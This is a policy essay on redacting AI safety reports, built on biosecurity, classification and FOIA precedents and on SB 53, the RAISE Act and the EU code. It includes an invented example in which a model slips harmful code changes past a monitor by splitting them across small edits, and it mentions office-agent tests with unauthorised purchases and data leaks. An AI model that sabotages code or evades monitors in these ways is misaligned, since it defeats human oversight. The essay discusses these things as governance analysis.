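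For alignment methods, the commercial stakes may be higher. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, Astra caused unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks, 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models were given the standard instructions on when to ask a user for approval, which the first test left out, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. A business would pay for that improvement whether or not it cared about AI risk. OpenAI's card describes the training only in outline. The model works through many examples of how the company's principles apply, and training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Rivals can adopt the approach, but they would have to write their own examples and build their own grading.

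That is a sensible compromise when the details would also make models more capable. If a method mainly changes what a model is willing to do, the developer should publish it in enough detail for others to use. The developer gives up its advantage only for the time rivals would have needed to find the method themselves, and during that time the rivals' customers and the public are better protected. If the method would also make rivals' models much stronger, the developer can publish its measured effect and share the details privately. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* takes a similar approach to evidence. It says that not everyone needs the commercially sensitive details, but that third parties should review the developer's full justification and that publishing a version, redacted if necessary, is valuable.

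Developers can also share a tool without sharing everything behind it. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that reads a written policy and judges content against it, so other companies can use it with their own policies. OpenAI reported that it scored 82.9% on a content-moderation test, compared with 82.8% for the company's internal version. The score combines how much harmful content a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. On another test, the larger released version scored 79.3% and the internal one 81.3%. OpenAI also reported that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better. These tests cover ordinary moderation, so they do not measure how well the tool would stop a determined attacker.

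A developer that keeps an alignment method secret should still publish its results from before and after using the method. It would be good if this prompted rivals to look for the same improvement.

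## How biosecurity and defence publish part of a document

Biologists and defence officials have both tried to publish a conclusion while withholding the details behind it. The best-known attempt in biology failed within four months. Governments have more practice, and an AI developer could copy much of their procedure for classified documents, though governments use it to withhold far more than they need to.

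### Two papers on bird flu

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Two laboratories with American government funding each produced a mutated virus that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one laboratory, at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and worked with less virulent strains.

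Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September, before any security review. He described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*. American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review both. The board had no legal power to stop or change either paper, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains.

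The U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) voted unanimously against publishing the H5N1 research in full. On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations, according to a statement by the journal's editor in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the work, made the request public on 20 December in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The journals could print the general conclusions, and the authors were to add explanations of the research's benefits and their laboratories' safety measures. In return, the government said it was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need, such as scientists watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

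Fouchier's team disagreed but sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. In January the two lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. After a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication.

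The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's methods and data after some scientific clarifications. The health secretary and the director of NIH accepted this advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June in a free issue.

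### Why the redaction failed

The majority of the board now thought that the mutations in the papers did not make a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, but it still wanted the papers to leave out anything that would help someone build a virus with both properties. The six dissenters concluded from the same manuscript that Fouchier's viruses appeared to be as lethal as the original and did spread through the air. They also doubted that the mutations would help surveillance soon, since the virus might evolve differently in nature.

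There was also a practical reason. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that officials "couldn't make redaction work". They had no good international mechanism for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. The board's findings support him. The majority and the minority agreed in March that there was a "critical need" for such a mechanism, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Export control was probably one of them. American rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, so if the methods were withheld, sending them to a foreign laboratory could have required a licence.

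Many of the people who needed the details were abroad, in countries where H5N1 was common in birds. Flu surveillance depends on those countries sharing samples of their viruses. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013) lists a statement from 30 December 2011 in which the WHO warned that the research could undermine a new international agreement on preparing for flu pandemics. The board's majority feared that other countries would think the United States was keeping useful health information from them.

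The review also came too late. Fouchier had already announced his result, and both laboratories had used well-known techniques, so a skilled virologist could get a good idea of what to try from the conclusion alone. The board concluded that reviewers should look for such problems early in a project, well before there is a manuscript.

An AI developer can avoid the worst of this by choosing who will receive the full details, getting their agreement and settling the legal questions before it redacts and publishes the document. It has an advantage over the virologists of 2011 because government institutes that test AI models already exist and can receive the details. But a test result about a virus could matter to health officials in any country, and no institute has the job of passing it on to all of them.

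AI companies, unlike the virologists, often prefer to withhold findings, so an advisory board for AI would mostly have to argue for disclosure. A company could easily ignore the board's advice if it stayed private. The NSABB published its split vote and the dissenters' reasons, and a developer could promise to do the same.

### American policy on dangerous biology

In March 2012 the government moved the main decision from the manuscript to the grant application. Federal agencies had to look for risk in any proposal that combined one of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins with one of seven kinds of result, such as making an agent spread more easily. Later policies added a higher level of review for research that might create a pandemic virus. A 2013 rule on H5N1 required that researchers expect to share their results broadly. Government-wide guidance in 2017 called only for results to be "responsibly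 communicated", which left room for withholding some of them.

These policies depended on people recognising that their own work was covered. Epstein reports that only four proposals went through the health department's special review in the seven years after 2017. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create such viruses. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the research.

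A new policy combining the separate rules was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the president signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials released the replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July 2026 and came out on 28 July.

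The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that is substantially likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society, including by creating an information hazard. If a proposal only might have such a result, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The policy no longer uses a list of pathogens. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". Scientists who find that their work may be dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, or they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

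The rules on publication are much weaker. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took, any conditions their funder set on handling information, and the status of their institution's review. Journals "should consider" special procedures for risky papers. The policy gives nobody the power to order a redaction and creates no channel for sharing withheld methods, although the board had called for one 14 years earlier.

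Microbiologists object to the policy's breadth. Their professional society, ASM, said it would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will confuse people, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. Borderline research remains suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place.

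Most AI developers' work falls outside the policy. It does not ban purely computational research unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved, and it cannot stop privately funded experiments. But it could affect a developer that pays a university to test in a laboratory whether its model helps novices. A university with federal life sciences funding must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it, and each year report any that meets them.

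Developers could copy two parts of this system. Researchers with a borderline project must plan how they will handle its information before they start, including when to warn a journal. A developer could likewise decide who will see the results of a dangerous test before running it and before anyone knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The review body may also audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project raises no concern. A developer could have an outsider check a random sample of the passages it cleared for release, as well as those it removed. But scientists comply with these rules because the government can stop their funding, and nobody has similar power over what a private AI company publishes.

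### How governments classify documents

Defence has a more complete procedure for separating what the public can read from what it cannot. In the United States, the rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system.

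When the navy has a new sonar, an official with the authority to make an *original classification* decides which facts about it need protection. The official can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it concerns a listed subject such as weapons or intelligence, and the official can describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage". If there is significant doubt about whether to classify something, the official must leave it unclassified. Officials may not classify information to hide a crime or a mistake, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

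The official's decisions go into a *classification guide*. The sonar's guide might list the sonar's existence as public and its maximum range as Secret until 2036. Thousands of engineers and officers can then apply these decisions without making their own. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that more than two thousand guides were in use when the order came out. Applying a guide, or copying the marking from an earlier document, is called *derivative classification* and accounts for nearly all classification. For the 2014 fiscal year, ISOO reported 46,800 original decisions and about 77.5 million derivative ones.

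Authors mark each paragraph as Unclassified (U), Confidential (C), Secret (S) or Top Secret (TS). The whole document takes the highest marking in it. If 3 of the 40 paragraphs in a sonar report are Secret and the rest are Unclassified, the report is Secret, but anyone preparing a public version can see which 37 paragraphs to keep. The document also shows who classified it, or which guide they used, and when the classification ends.

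Writing a new version of a document sometimes works better than redacting the original. The order tells officials to put secrets in a separate annex where feasible. Intelligence agencies write *tearlines*, short passages that give the substance of a report without its sources or methods. An analyst might tell every submarine captain, "The other navy can hear our submarines from further away than we thought," and name the spy who found this out only in the full report. A tearline also avoids black bars, whose length and position can help a reader guess what is under them.

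To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at its level, and whoever holds the document must decide that the person needs it for official work. The second requirement is known as *need-to-know*. Under it, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on sonar has no right to see files on missiles.

To guard against mosaic inference, officials can classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the test for classification and that the separate facts do not reveal. This is called classification by compilation. Each paragraph keeps its (U) marking, for unclassified, and a note explains which combination is classified. A developer that keeps a list of published facts could add similar notes, such as "The number of chips and their utilisation are public, so do not publish the length of the run."

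Officials must set a date or event for declassification. If they cannot choose an earlier date or event, the default is 10 years, or up to 25 for more sensitive information. Most historically valuable records are automatically declassified at 25 years, although agencies can claim exemptions. FAS describes the principle that no information may stay classified indefinitely as one of the order's outstanding features.

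People who hold classified information can challenge its classification, and anyone can ask an agency to review a document for release. If the agency refuses, either request can go to a panel that includes officials from other agencies.

An AI developer could start with a guide. Part of one might look like this invented example:

| Fact | Who may see it | Reason for limit | Limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
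| That the developer tests for hacking ability | Anyone | None | – |
| An unreleased model's score on the test | Government, evaluators | Competition | When the model comes out |
| A working attack the model found | The maker of the software | Misuse | 30 days after the patch |
| What triggers the test's monitoring | Evaluators | The developer's security | When the developer replaces the monitor |

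With such a guide, an engineer writing an incident report in a hurry would not have to work out from scratch what is sensitive, and two teams would be more likely to treat the same fact the same way. The guide also suits a field that changes quickly, since most of its limits expire when a particular event happens and few facts about a model will matter commercially for 10 years. The government's ban on secrecy to avoid embarrassment carries over to companies, but its ban on secrecy to restrain competition does not, because protecting a lead is a legitimate aim for a company.

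The company would still lack an independent classifier. Like the company's own staff, government classifiers work for the organisation whose secrets they keep, but the panel and the courts can correct them. AI companies also have no shared pool of cleared readers. A biologist with a government clearance can read secret files from several agencies if each agrees that she needs them. An outside AI expert usually has to sign a separate agreement with each company, and cannot discuss one company's findings with another's evaluators. Leaking classified information can lead to prison, while an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement mainly risks a lawsuit and the loss of future work.

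### Too many secrets

Officials who helped run the US classification system have said that it keeps too much secret. At a congressional hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated that about half of classified information did not need to be classified, and the head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) said the share was more than half. Thomas Kean, who led the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret.

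These figures are impressions, although the people who gave them had seen a great deal of classified material. In 2006 ISOO checked a sample of the records that agencies had withdrawn from the open shelves of the National Archives, and found that about a third did not clearly qualify for secrecy. That is better evidence, but the records were unusual because the public had already been able to read them. The appeals panel has released at least part of the material in most of the cases it has decided, but people tend to appeal when they have strong grounds. None of this gives a reliable overall rate, but all of it suggests that agencies keep too much secret.

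Incentives explain much of the problem. Officials can lose their careers for releasing a secret by mistake, but will probably face no consequences for marking a harmless paragraph Secret. Derivative classification then copies the mistake into thousands of other documents. Officials also classify information to avoid embarrassment, despite the ban on doing so. In 1971, Erwin Griswold argued for the government that newspapers should not publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989, he wrote that he had seen no trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that classifiers worried mainly about embarrassing the government.

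Reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2010 Thomas Blanton, who runs a private archive of declassified documents, showed Congress two releases of one White House email. One had the middle blacked out and the other had the top and bottom blacked out, so a reader with both could recover nearly all of the email. According to Blanton, the same reviewer had made both redactions days apart. A developer that releases several versions of a report should keep every redacted copy and check each new version against them.

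The incentives in an AI company are similar, since leaking a training method can end an employee's career, while cutting a harmless sentence from a risk report has no consequences for them. The company can discourage unnecessary cuts by requiring whoever makes each cut to give their name and the specific harm it would prevent, and by publishing how often its outside checker disagreed. AI companies have no equivalent of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which can inspect government agencies and report what it finds.

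### Making an agency explain its cuts

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. The law has nine exemptions, including ones for properly classified information and trade secrets. A requester who sues is at a disadvantage because only the agency knows what is in the withheld text.

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, ran into this when he sued the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. The Commission defended its refusal in general terms. In 1973, in *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a federal appeals court in Washington pointed out that Vaughn could not argue against reasons this vague, and that a judge who had to read every page without an opponent's help would be doing the work of both sides. It told the agency to itemise what it was withholding and tie each part to a particular exemption.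 Lawyers now call such a list a *Vaughn index*. An entry might read:

> Document 14 is a six-page memo dated 3 May 2024. We have withheld paragraphs 2 and 3 on page 4, which describe how inspectors choose sites to visit, because site owners could use them to predict visits. They fall under Exemption 7(E), which covers law enforcement techniques. We have released the rest.

The requester can now argue that the owners already know how inspectors choose, or that one of the two paragraphs must be harmless. Agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, so they cannot withhold a whole document because of two paragraphs.

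If the index does not settle the matter, the judge can read the documents in private, which lawyers call inspection *in camera*. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that the law did not let judges inspect classified documents to review whether they were properly classified. Congress changed the law the next year to allow it. Judges still use the power sparingly in national security cases and usually accept a detailed sworn statement from the agency. When even an index would reveal the secret, courts let an agency refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records.

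FOIA does not apply to companies, though it can cover a report that a developer has given to a federal agency. The agency may still withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A developer could copy the index with little change, since it already knows what it cut and why. Replacing the judge is harder, but the company could give an evaluator the full text and the index, and agree in advance to restore any passage if the evaluator rejects the reason for cutting it. This would be a much stronger check than letting the evaluator comment on the cuts. The evaluator would still be less independent than a federal judge, who has the job for life, because it may depend on the company for access to its next model.

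### The hydrogen bomb article

All these procedures assume that the information is still secret. In 1979 the American government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He had worked out the principle from encyclopaedia articles, other public documents, interviews and tours of weapons factories. His editors had sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy.

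The department asked the magazine to remove about a fifth of the text. When the editors refused, the government went to court under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The government's lawyers admitted some of the facts were already public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", which is the argument for classification by compilation. Judge Robert Warren doubted that anyone could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He wrote that a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", and in March he barred publication.

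The secret lasted six more months. People could infer from the lawsuit that Morland was close to the truth, and others tried to repeat his work. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with sensitive design information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, described his own version of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

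The government had the legal power to ban publication, which no AI company has, but it still could not keep secret a conclusion that several people could reach from public facts. It did have another protection that an AI developer might lack, because a country that understood the principle of the hydrogen bomb still needed nuclear material, factories and a working atomic bomb to set it off. A rival AI company that works out a training method may already have all the chips it needs.

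The government probably should have said nothing when the draft arrived. Outsiders often publish guesses about the size or training of AI models and ask the developer to comment. If the developer corrects the wrong guesses and ignores the right one, its silence confirms the right one. The developer should give the same answer to every guess, as agencies do when they refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, and start doing so before anyone guesses correctly.

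## Redacting an AI safety report under current law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required some AI companies to explain the redactions in their published safety documents, much as American courts require federal agencies to explain theirs. New York has copied the redaction rule almost word for word. Under the EU's code of practice, companies give the regulator the full report and publish a summary. Outsiders can't contest a redaction under any of these rules, so they have to rely on the company to redact carefully.

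### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its disclosure duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish two documents. A *frontier AI framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it sets thresholds, secures unreleased model weights and uses third-party evaluators. A *transparency report* comes out with each new model and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

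A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers do not have to publish findings about lesser risks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact these documents on five grounds, if the redaction is "necessary". The examples here are invented.

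| Ground | What a developer might cut | What it could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The data it used to train a model for a hacking test | How long the training took and how much it raised the score |
| The developer's cybersecurity | A gap in the controls on model weights | The kind of attacker the controls should stop |
| Public safety | The name of a virus | The category of weapon and the test result |
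| National security | A threat that an intelligence agency described in confidence | That the company consulted the government |
| Other federal or state law | Personal data about a tester | The tester's qualifications |

The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, and the published version must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction to the extent that the reason for redacting allows. A note such as "We removed the name of a virus because it could help an attacker" would probably be enough, because it states what kind of fact is missing and what harm it could do, but a black bar marked "confidential" probably would not.

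Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not give any official the right to see the unredacted text on request, so the state would probably have to investigate or sue to find out whether a redaction was justified.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The ban has no exception for redacted documents. A developer that redacted only the unfavorable findings could therefore break the law even if it had a valid ground for each redaction.

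Developers can avoid the redaction rule fairly easily because the law requires only summaries of risk assessments, and leaving a detail out of a summary is arguably not redaction. A company could publish a two-page summary of a 100-page assessment without having to explain what it left out.

Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents, although developers often hold other companies' confidential information under non-disclosure agreements. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. If that summary included a supplier's secrets, the developer might have to break either its contract or the law. Developers should make sure their contracts allow disclosure to regulators.

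### New York and the EU

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same five grounds for redaction as California's law and the same duties to explain redactions and keep the full text. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted document, but the final version has no such clause. It does let a new state office write rules requiring further reporting or publication, and those rules could provide similar access.

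The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to give the AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They must also provide a full report on each model by the time they release it in Europe, although the AI Office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. They may redact the full report only if national security law requires it. The report must explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check the company's reading of the results against answers the company did not choose.

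The public gets much less. Companies must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and need not publish one for a model that meets the code's test for being as safe as an earlier model. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards or security if published. The code does not require them to mark or explain what they removed.

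| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who automatically gets the full text | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office |
| Must the public version explain cuts? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the company keeps | The unredacted text, for 5 years | The same | Detailed records of the model, its tests and its safeguards, for 10 years after release |

A company subject to both California's law and the code could write the full report for the AI Office first, then redact it to make the public version. If it marked each redaction as California requires, Europeans would also learn what was missing.

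### Testing procedures as trade secrets

In American law, a *trade secret* is information that a company keeps secret and that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. Hattingh (2025) explains in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that a company's architecture, data and compute can all qualify. So can its knowledge of what does not work, or the fact that it has achieved some capability. Trade secrets therefore include more than capability secrets. For example, a cheap way to test a model can be a trade secret even if it would not help anyone build a stronger model.

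Hattingh argues that a company could legally remove the substance of a safety document. Suppose it invents a very efficient test that any competitor could copy after hearing the basic idea. The company could treat the whole procedure as a trade secret and redact it, leaving readers with a result and no way to judge it. He also expects companies to claim secrecy in doubtful cases, since usually only a court examines such a claim.

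He was writing about draft bills, but SB 53 passed two weeks later with the trade secret exemption he criticised. His example is extreme. Most tests can be described in outline without revealing how to copy them, and the word "necessary" should stop a company from cutting a whole page when cutting a phrase would be enough. Doubtful claims seem to me the greater danger, because nobody outside the company routinely checks them.

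A recent case suggests that courts may be sceptical of broad trade secret claims. Another California law, AB 2013, requires AI companies to publish a high-level summary of their training data and has no exception for trade secrets. Elon Musk's company xAI argued that this would take its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, expected xAI to struggle with this argument because secrecy is easier to claim for specific instructions than for general descriptions. For example, a company can say that it filters its data without revealing how.

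In March 2026 a federal court found that xAI was unlikely to succeed on this claim as written. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the court's criticism of xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading. The ruling only denied a temporary block on the law, and PPC Land reports that the case could continue. But a developer defending a redaction in court would benefit from a record of exactly what the secret was and why it was valuable.

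The industry mainly objected that SB 53 required too much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. They preferred a full exemption for confidential information to a rule that made companies justify redactions. They also warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the risk summaries sent to the state. Anthropic supported the bill and wrote that it would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did.

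The warning about theft is reasonable, and SB 53 directs the state to restrict access to the summaries. The case for a complete exemption is weaker, because an exemption would save companies some work but leave readers unaware that anything was missing. California's legislators had already made large concessions by September 2025, when they dropped independent audits from the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

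Hattingh proposes two remedies. Under the first, a company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. It could still withhold it to protect public safety or national security. Under the second, companies would send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge them. The company would get a hearing and could suggest another way to inform the public. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already allow such challenges and let members of the public ask for one. An attorney general would need technical staff to review redactions well, since lawyers alone could seldom tell whether a training detail would help a competitor.

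Hattingh thinks the first remedy is urgent because courts may protect a company's expectation of secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court protected pesticide data that Monsanto had given the government under a promise of secrecy, but not data it submitted after a change in the law ended that promise. If AI companies get used to a law that always protects their trade secrets, they may later be able to argue that a stricter law takes their property. California and New York have both adopted the exemption without his exception, so by his reasoning, adding it could get harder the longer they wait.

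### Enforcement and practice since January 2026

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following its own published framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law sets a low floor, since a company chooses its own safety plan and then has to follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The same month, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that the office was building an AI accountability programme, though its investigation of xAI concerned sexual images rather than safety reports.

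The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published the relevant part of its framework. A company that redacts a commitment makes it much harder for outsiders to notice when it breaks the commitment, so it should have a very strong reason to redact it.

SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions, but not to state whether a report's conclusion still holds without the redacted material, which is often what readers most need to know. Some published reports, such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, include this information anyway.

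### A procedure for redacting

A developer can meet the legal duties and keep the report useful by following six steps:

1. **Finish the full version first.** If the authors write with publication in mind, they will leave things out without recording it. Save this version where nobody can edit it.
2. **Cut the smallest unit that removes the danger.** Try a word or a number before a sentence, and a sentence before a page. Every cut needs a legal ground and a specific harm.
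3. **Replace what you cut.** Put a general term or a range in brackets where the detail was. The range must contain the true figure and stay on the same side of any threshold. If a score of 64% has crossed a threshold of 60%, "60% to 80%" tells readers so, while "50% to 70%" hides it. Do not centre ranges on the true figure, or readers will learn to take the midpoint.
4. **State what type of evidence is missing and why**, as SB 53 requires.
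5. **Say whether the conclusion depends on the missing evidence.** If it does, say who outside the company has seen that evidence. If nobody has, say that too.
6. **Have someone who did not write the report check it.** They should read the public version first and write down how dangerous they think the model is, then read the full version and see whether their view changes.

The order in the last step matters because a person who has read the full version cannot easily forget it. The checker should also test the public version for mosaic inference and inspect the file itself, because a black box drawn over text in a PDF can leave the words underneath, where anyone can copy them.

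### One passage, redacted

In an invented example, a developer has tested whether its model can sabotage the company's software. A *monitor*, a program that reads the model's changes to the code, is supposed to catch this. The full version reads:

> We tested whether the model could slip harmful changes into our code without our monitor noticing. We first trained the model on our own past security reviews for two weeks. The monitor missed 36 of 400 attempts (9%), including 31 of the 50 in which the model split one harmful change across several small edits. When the monitor raised an alarm, it took a median of 40 minutes. Before the test, we decided that a miss rate above 5% would require a person to review every change the model makes to our security software. We have introduced that review, and we judge the risk to be low only while it continues.

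The public version changes three phrases:

> We tested whether the model could make harmful changes to our code without our monitor detecting them. We prepared the model by training it on [one type of data] for two weeks. The monitor missed 36 of 400 attempts (9%). It missed 31 of the 50 in which the model used [one technique]. When the monitor raised an alarm, it took a median of [less than two hours]. Before the test, we decided that a miss rate above 5% would require a person to review every change the model makes to our security software. We have introduced that review. We judge the risk to be low, but only while the review continues.

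A redaction statement follows it:

> We removed the name of a technique and an exact delay because they would help someone evade our monitor. We removed the type of training data because it is a trade secret. Our conclusion does not depend on these details and holds for any delay under two hours. A colleague who did not write this report has compared it with the full version.

The company keeps a log of what it cut, similar to a *Vaughn index* but with the secrets included:

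| Full text | Public text | Ground and harm | Why the conclusion still holds | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "our own past security reviews" | "one type of data" | Trade secret: rivals could train stronger models on their own reviews | Readers can see that the testers spent two weeks on training | In 12 months |
| "split one harmful change across several small edits" | "one technique" | Cybersecurity: an employee or a model could copy it | The number of misses is still there | When the monitor catches it reliably |
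| "40 minutes" | "less than two hours" | Cybersecurity: it shows how long an intruder has | The review does not rely on a fast alarm | When the company replaces the monitor |
| "31 of the 50" | Unchanged | The author proposed a cut for cybersecurity, and the checker refused | Without this number, readers would not know that one technique usually works | – |

The log should also name the person who made each cut and the person who checked it. It should include refused cuts, because they show that the checker could overrule the author and because the next author may propose the same cuts. The log contains all the secrets, so the company should protect it as carefully as the full report.

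### How a bad redaction shows

Suppose the developer had instead removed every result for the technique that worked. The middle of the public version might then read:

> The monitor caught 345 of 350 attempts (98.6%). [We removed results for one technique to protect our cybersecurity.]

Both sentences are true, and the company has marked the cut and stated the grounds for it. But a reader would think the monitor misses 1.4% of attempts, when it missed 9% overall and 62% of those using one technique. A cut like this could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

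A careful reader could catch this without seeing the full text. The company said it would bring in human review only if the monitor missed more than 5% of attempts, and then it did. A miss rate of 1.4% does not explain that decision, so the omitted results must be worse. If another part of the report mentioned 400 attempts, the reader would also know that 50 were omitted. Even if the monitor missed all 50, the overall miss rate could be at most 55 in 400, or about 14%, and the redaction would have protected little except the company's reputation.

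A company is also probably protecting itself if its report gives exact figures for the tests that went well but only ranges for those that went badly. The stated ground for a redaction may not fit what was removed. A training method can be a trade secret, but a company that claims trade secrecy for its monitor's failure rate should have to explain how a competitor could use that number.

A reader who notices such a mismatch should ask the company for the total number of attempts, the overall result and the threshold. The company can provide these without naming the technique. If it refuses, the reader has good reason to ask a regulator or third-party evaluator to read the unredacted report.

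## Giving outside evaluators access

A third-party evaluator can read what a developer has cut from its public reports and tell everyone else whether the cuts matter. How much this helps depends on what the developer lets the evaluator see and what the evaluator is allowed to say.

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", which means letting people use a model without handing it over, normally through an online service. The developer can then control what people do with the model and make it hard to copy or modify. Before this, developers worried about misuse had tended either to release a model for anyone to download or to keep it to themselves. Shevlane was writing mainly about ordinary users, but a developer can use the same arrangement to give an evaluator more access than a customer gets, for example by turning off the safeguards, while keeping the model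 on its own machines.

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss a lot. They wanted auditors to be able to inspect a model's internal workings, train it further and read documents about how the developer built it.

### Grades of access

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What it exposes |
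|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What a customer can get the model to do | Nothing that a customer could not learn |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Hazardous answers; the abilities of an unreleased model |
| Visible reasoning | Whether the model noticed the test or planned to cheat | Text that a rival could train its own model on |
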